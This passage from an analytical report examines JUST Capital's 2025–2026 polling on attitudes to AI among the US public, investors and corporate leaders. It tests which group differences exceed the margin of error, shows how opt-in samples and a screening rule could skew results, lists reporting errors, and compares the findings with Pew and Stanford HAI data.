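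Demand for regulation was already high before that incident. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. In May, 77% of registered voters told Fox News that federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found in June that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach.

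The results on competition with China vary more. Slightly under half of the adults in AP-NORC's poll said competing with China was extremely or very important for the government, while about 8 in 10 said the same about keeping AI under human control. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China and 81% put safety before innovation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). These were separate questions, so they do not show which aim people would choose if the two conflicted. When Fox News asked registered voters to choose in December 2025, 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China.

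## How far can the gaps and JUST Capital's account of them be trusted?

The largest gaps between the groups, on optimism and safety spending, are far too big for chance to explain. But chance could account for most of the differences in concern about safety, and for some of the changes between survey waves that JUST Capital attributes to news or market mood. JUST Capital publishes enough detail for readers to check this. Its reports also contain errors, a few of which reverse the direction of a trend.

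### Which differences are larger than chance

When a pollster compares two samples, each adds its own random error. If both samples were random, the margin of error on the difference between them would be:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

Here p₁ is the share of the first sample that gave a particular answer and n₁ is the size of that sample, while p₂ and n₂ are the same for the second sample. In Fall 2025, 53% of 2,052 members of the public and 46% of 111 corporate leaders were highly concerned about safety and security. This 7-point gap is smaller than its margin of error of about 10 points, nearly all of which is due to the small number of corporate leaders. The two groups may therefore have been equally concerned.

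The same formula gives these results for other comparisons:

| Comparison | Result | Difference | Margin of error | Beyond chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism, corporate leaders and public, Fall 2025 | 93% and 58% | 35 points | 5 points | Yes |
| Spending over 5% on safety, public and corporate leaders, Spring 2026 | 59% and 30% | 29 points | 9 points | Yes |
| Safety concern, investors and corporate leaders, Fall 2025 | 62% and 46% | 16 points | 13 points | Yes |
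| Safety concern, investors and public, Fall 2025 | 62% and 53% | 9 points | 10 points | No |
| Investors' safety concern, Fall 2025 to Spring 2026 | 62% to 50% | 12 points | 14 points | No |
| Investors' safety concern, Spring to Summer 2026 | 50% to 62% | 12 points | 14 points | No |
| Investors' concern about social stability, Spring to Summer 2026 | 38% to 55% | 17 points | 14 points | Yes |

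Corporate leaders appeared to go from least to most worried about safety in Spring 2026, but this may also be random variation. They were only 5 points ahead of the public, and the margin of error was again about 10 points.

JUST Capital linked the fall in investors' concern about safety to confidence in AI's economic benefits, and the return to 62% to events such as the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model. But even if investors' opinions had not changed, two random samples of 100 would differ by 12 points or more about one time in eleven. Opinion may have changed, but samples of 100 are too small to detect most changes of this size. JUST Capital would need about 750 investors in each wave to bring the margin of error on the difference between waves down to 5 points.

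The news is a better explanation for the rise in investors' concern about social stability, which exceeded the margin of error. But that rise could still be due to chance, because the survey tracks so many figures. JUST Capital asks three groups about AI's effect on 11 areas, from productivity to privacy, so each wave has 33 possible changes. At the 95% level, we would expect one or two of them to exceed their margins even if nobody had changed their mind.

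JUST Capital was more careful about safety spending and described the results as roughly stable. Newsio reports that 59% of corporate leaders chose "up to 5%" in Fall 2025. The later figures were 66% and 54%, and both changes could be due to chance.

### Why opt-in samples add more error

None of these margins covers the error that comes from people choosing whether to take part, which can be much larger.

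Suppose a pollster invites 1,000 investors to answer a survey about AI, and 400 of them are highly concerned about AI safety. If 20% of those 400 respond but only 10% of the other 600 do, the pollster receives 80 responses from concerned investors and 60 from the rest. The survey would find that 57% are highly concerned, when the true figure is 40%. Inviting ten times as many investors would reduce the margin of error but leave the result at 57%.

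The error could also be in the opposite direction. Executives who sell their time through an expert network may know more about AI than other executives, or have more to gain from it. Weighting can correct for age or region, but only partly for interest in the subject, because pollsters have no census figures for it.

The published ranges for the public are also hard to interpret. Harris's credible interval was slightly narrower in Spring 2026 (2.5 points) than in Fall 2025 (2.6 points), although the sample was less than half the size. For a general survey of 1,007 adults in October 2026, JUST Capital gave 3.6 points. These figures may all be correct, since a credible interval depends on the statistical model used, but JUST Capital does not explain the differences.

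The 29-point gap in safety spending is about 20 points even at the low end of its margin of error, so self-selection would have to distort the results by at least that much to remove it. The gap also appeared in other waves, but this is weaker support than it seems because The Harris Poll and Gerson Lehrman Group recruited respondents each time, and any bias in their panels could have recurred.

### What screening does to the public's answers

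Optimism in the public survey rose from 58% to 66% in Spring 2026, but the survey's new screen could account for the whole rise if about 37% of the adults it excluded were optimistic.

The Summer 2026 figure is better evidence than the Spring one that the public had become more hopeful. In Summer, 80% of adults passed the screen and 70% of those were optimistic, or 56% of all adults. The total would match the original 58% only if about 10% of the excluded adults were optimistic. If 37% of them were, as assumed in the Spring calculation, the total would be about 63%.

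The same test gives different results for other questions:

- **Economic growth.** The share of the public expecting AI to help rose from 47% to 59% between Fall 2025 and Summer 2026. Screening could explain the whole increase only if almost nobody in the excluded group shared that view.
- **Investor returns.** The share rose from 52% to 72%. Screening cannot explain all of this, because 72% of the qualifying 80% is already about 58% of all adults.
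- **Safety and security.** The share of the public who were highly concerned fell from 53% to 47% between Fall 2025 and Spring 2026. Screening could explain this if about 68% of the excluded adults were highly concerned. That is possible, but people who ignore AI could just as well be less worried about it than everyone else.

The same screening rule also counted more people as the public in Summer than in Spring. The qualifying share rose from 72% to 80%, presumably because more people had started to use AI or become curious about it. If these newcomers were less enthusiastic than established users, they would have lowered the Summer figure of 70%. The increase from 66% in Spring is itself about as large as chance could produce.

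To its credit, JUST Capital discloses both the screen and the new source of investors in footnotes to the main findings of its Spring 2026 report. But its release announcing that report describes the public sample only as 1,000 American adults. The Summer 2026 report gives the screening rule and the 80% figure in its methodology, but does not repeat the warning about comparisons. It calls the public's rise from 58% to 70% "the most consistent positive trend in the survey". The Fall 2026 release mentions neither the screen nor the warning.

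### Errors in the reports

The Summer 2026 report has the most serious errors, because several of its comparisons use the wrong starting date. The table compares the report's description of each change with the figures from all three waves.

| Expected effect of AI | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 | Change as reported in Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better worker productivity (public) | 47% | 60% | 56% | Up 9 points since Spring |
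| Better job satisfaction (public) | 36% | 49% | 50% | Up 14 points since Spring |
| Harm to the environment (investors) | 56% | 49% | 57% | Up from 49% |
| Harm to the environment (corporate leaders) | 34% | 55% | 47% | Up from 34% |

The public's optimism about productivity fell by 4 points after Spring, but JUST Capital reported a 9-point rise. The public's optimism about job satisfaction barely changed. JUST Capital labelled both Fall 2025 figures as Spring 2026 in the text, although a table in the same report dates them correctly.

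The environmental figures are correct, but JUST Capital compared investors with Spring 2026 and corporate leaders with Fall 2025. It used the earlier wave with the lower figure for each group, so it could report that concern was rising in both. Investors' expectations of harm had hardly changed since Fall 2025, and corporate leaders' expectations had fallen by 8 points since Spring 2026.

Another table in the report lists the fall in investors' concern about environmental harm, from 40% to 35%, as 15 points instead of 5. The error makes a change that could be due to chance look statistically significant.

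JUST Capital has also overstated how many people agree. The Fall 2025 report lists the 46% of corporate leaders who were highly concerned about safety among "majorities", although its key findings use the accurate phrase "majorities or pluralities". The Summer report says that majorities of investors and corporate leaders expect AI to harm the environment, but the figure for corporate leaders was 47%. In Spring, JUST Capital wrote that roughly three-quarters of every group expected AI to harm employment, but only 57% of the public did.

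Percentage changes can make small numbers sound dramatic. JUST Capital reported that the share of corporate leaders expecting large-scale job losses "jumped 70%" between Spring and Summer 2026. The share rose from 13% to 22%, or from about 13 people to 23, an increase that could be due to chance.

The mistakes extend beyond the quarterly reports. In its August 2026 release, JUST Capital said that daily AI users most often chose a federal agency to monitor AI safety, at 23%. But according to the same passage, 29% of daily users chose a coalition of technology leaders. The 23% figure is for the public as a whole.

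JUST Capital's largest overstatement was its October 2025 claim that 5% of AI spending would come to "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Even $100 billion would be 5% of $2 trillion, and press reports from the time suggest that total spending was much lower. Quartz put major technology companies' commitments to data centres, chips and other infrastructure in the hundreds of billions, and Newsio described spending in the trillions as a forecast for the end of the decade. If the total was $500 billion, 5% would be $25 billion. JUST Capital gave no calculation, but it may have confused the total with the share or added up plans covering many years.

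These errors do not consistently favour one conclusion. The mistake about productivity makes the public seem closer to business leaders, while the mistake about majorities makes corporate leaders seem more worried. Careless editing is therefore more likely than deliberate slant, although the different starting points for environmental concern are harder to explain as carelessness.

### How the press reported the first wave

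News coverage of the December 2025 report focused more on optimism than on safety. Newsio's story, apparently a repost from CNBC, opened with the contrast between enthusiastic business leaders and an unconvinced public, as did the stories in Quartz and TechRadar. JUST Capital had put this finding first in its report.

The gap was a reasonable choice of headline, since it is one of the most statistically secure results in the survey. Quartz's description of the general public as not "buying it" was less fair, because most of the public expected AI to do more good than harm.

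The Newsio story gives no sample sizes, so its readers could not tell that the figures for corporate leaders and investors each came from only about 100 people. It mentions that all three groups were concerned about safety, but only after several paragraphs on productivity and jobs.

JUST Capital gave the polling from the second wave exclusively to Stephanie Mehta, a magazine executive. She reported in a newsletter for business leaders that the public's optimism was up eight points since autumn 2025, a comparison that JUST Capital warned about in a footnote.

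### JUST Capital's interest in the results

JUST Capital earns money when companies want to know what the public expects of them. Its polling feeds into Just Intelligence, which had more than 100 corporate users on free accounts in December 2025, before the paid version was fully available. In February 2026, the month it released the second version, JUST Capital published a column in Fortune arguing that executives need "precise, decision-grade data" about their companies. In its August release on AI disclosure, it directed companies to Just Intelligence to compare themselves with public expectations and with their peers.

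Companies would have little reason to subscribe if a survey showed that they already met those expectations, so JUST Capital has an incentive to emphasise gaps and make them sound urgent. In its first report, it described the gaps as "key opportunities for impact, leadership, and competitive differentiation". By Summer 2026, it was warning corporate leaders that their chance to close a "trust gap" was narrowing, and promising that companies which made responsible AI part of their operations would earn lasting trust.

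The quarterly surveys provide little support for that promise. They ask what companies should do but don't test whether people trust a company more for doing it. An executive could accept every percentage in the reports and still doubt that spending more on safety would improve the company's reputation.

Some evidence also counts against a strong commercial bias. JUST Capital names its recruiters and publishes dates and sample sizes for every wave, and its Spring footnotes weakened its own headline about rising optimism. It has reported results that make the groups look more alike, including the increase in public optimism and the shared concern about safety. Harris conducted the survey of the public, although JUST Capital designed the questions for all three groups and ran the investor and corporate surveys itself.

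The percentages from each wave are therefore more reliable than JUST Capital's explanations of why they changed. Comparisons over time are safest when both figures come from the original reports.

### An outside check on the optimism gap

No other pollster appears to have asked the same three groups the same questions, but Pew Research Center (2025) similarly compared the US public with AI experts. It surveyed both groups in 2024 and found that the experts were far more positive about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs.

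Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives figures for the divide between experts and the US public:

| Share expecting a positive effect from AI | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 points |
| The economy | 69% | 21% | 48 points |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 points |

In JUST Capital's first wave, the gap between corporate leaders and the public on worker productivity was 51 points. Its closeness to the 50-point gap on jobs is partly luck, since the questions were different. The public was much more optimistic about productivity (47%) than about jobs (23%), so the level of optimism depends heavily on the question, but the existence of a large gap seems to depend on it much less.

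According to Stanford HAI, the experts' views did not differ much from the public's on elections and personal relationships, so the gap is less likely to come only from a general habit of giving favourable answers about a technology they work on.

However, AI experts are only a rough substitute for corporate leaders. Many experts build or study AI, while most of the executives in JUST Capital's survey work for companies that use it. Pew's results support the idea that people close to AI are more optimistic, but they don't show whether that optimism is right, since both groups may have professional reasons to be hopeful.

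Differences in income and sex could also explain part of the gap. In JUST Capital's polling, 34% of people with incomes below $50,000 thought AI would make their lives better, compared with 44% to 48% in the higher brackets. Pew found that male experts were more optimistic than female experts. Senior executives are richer than the average American and more likely to be men, so some of their optimism may have little to do with running a company. But the income difference is 10 to 14 points, much smaller than the 35-point gap between corporate leaders and the public.

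Pew also found that experts and the public both wanted more personal control over AI and worried that government oversight would be too lax. The corporate leaders JUST Capital surveyed were optimistic about AI and likewise supported more oversight.
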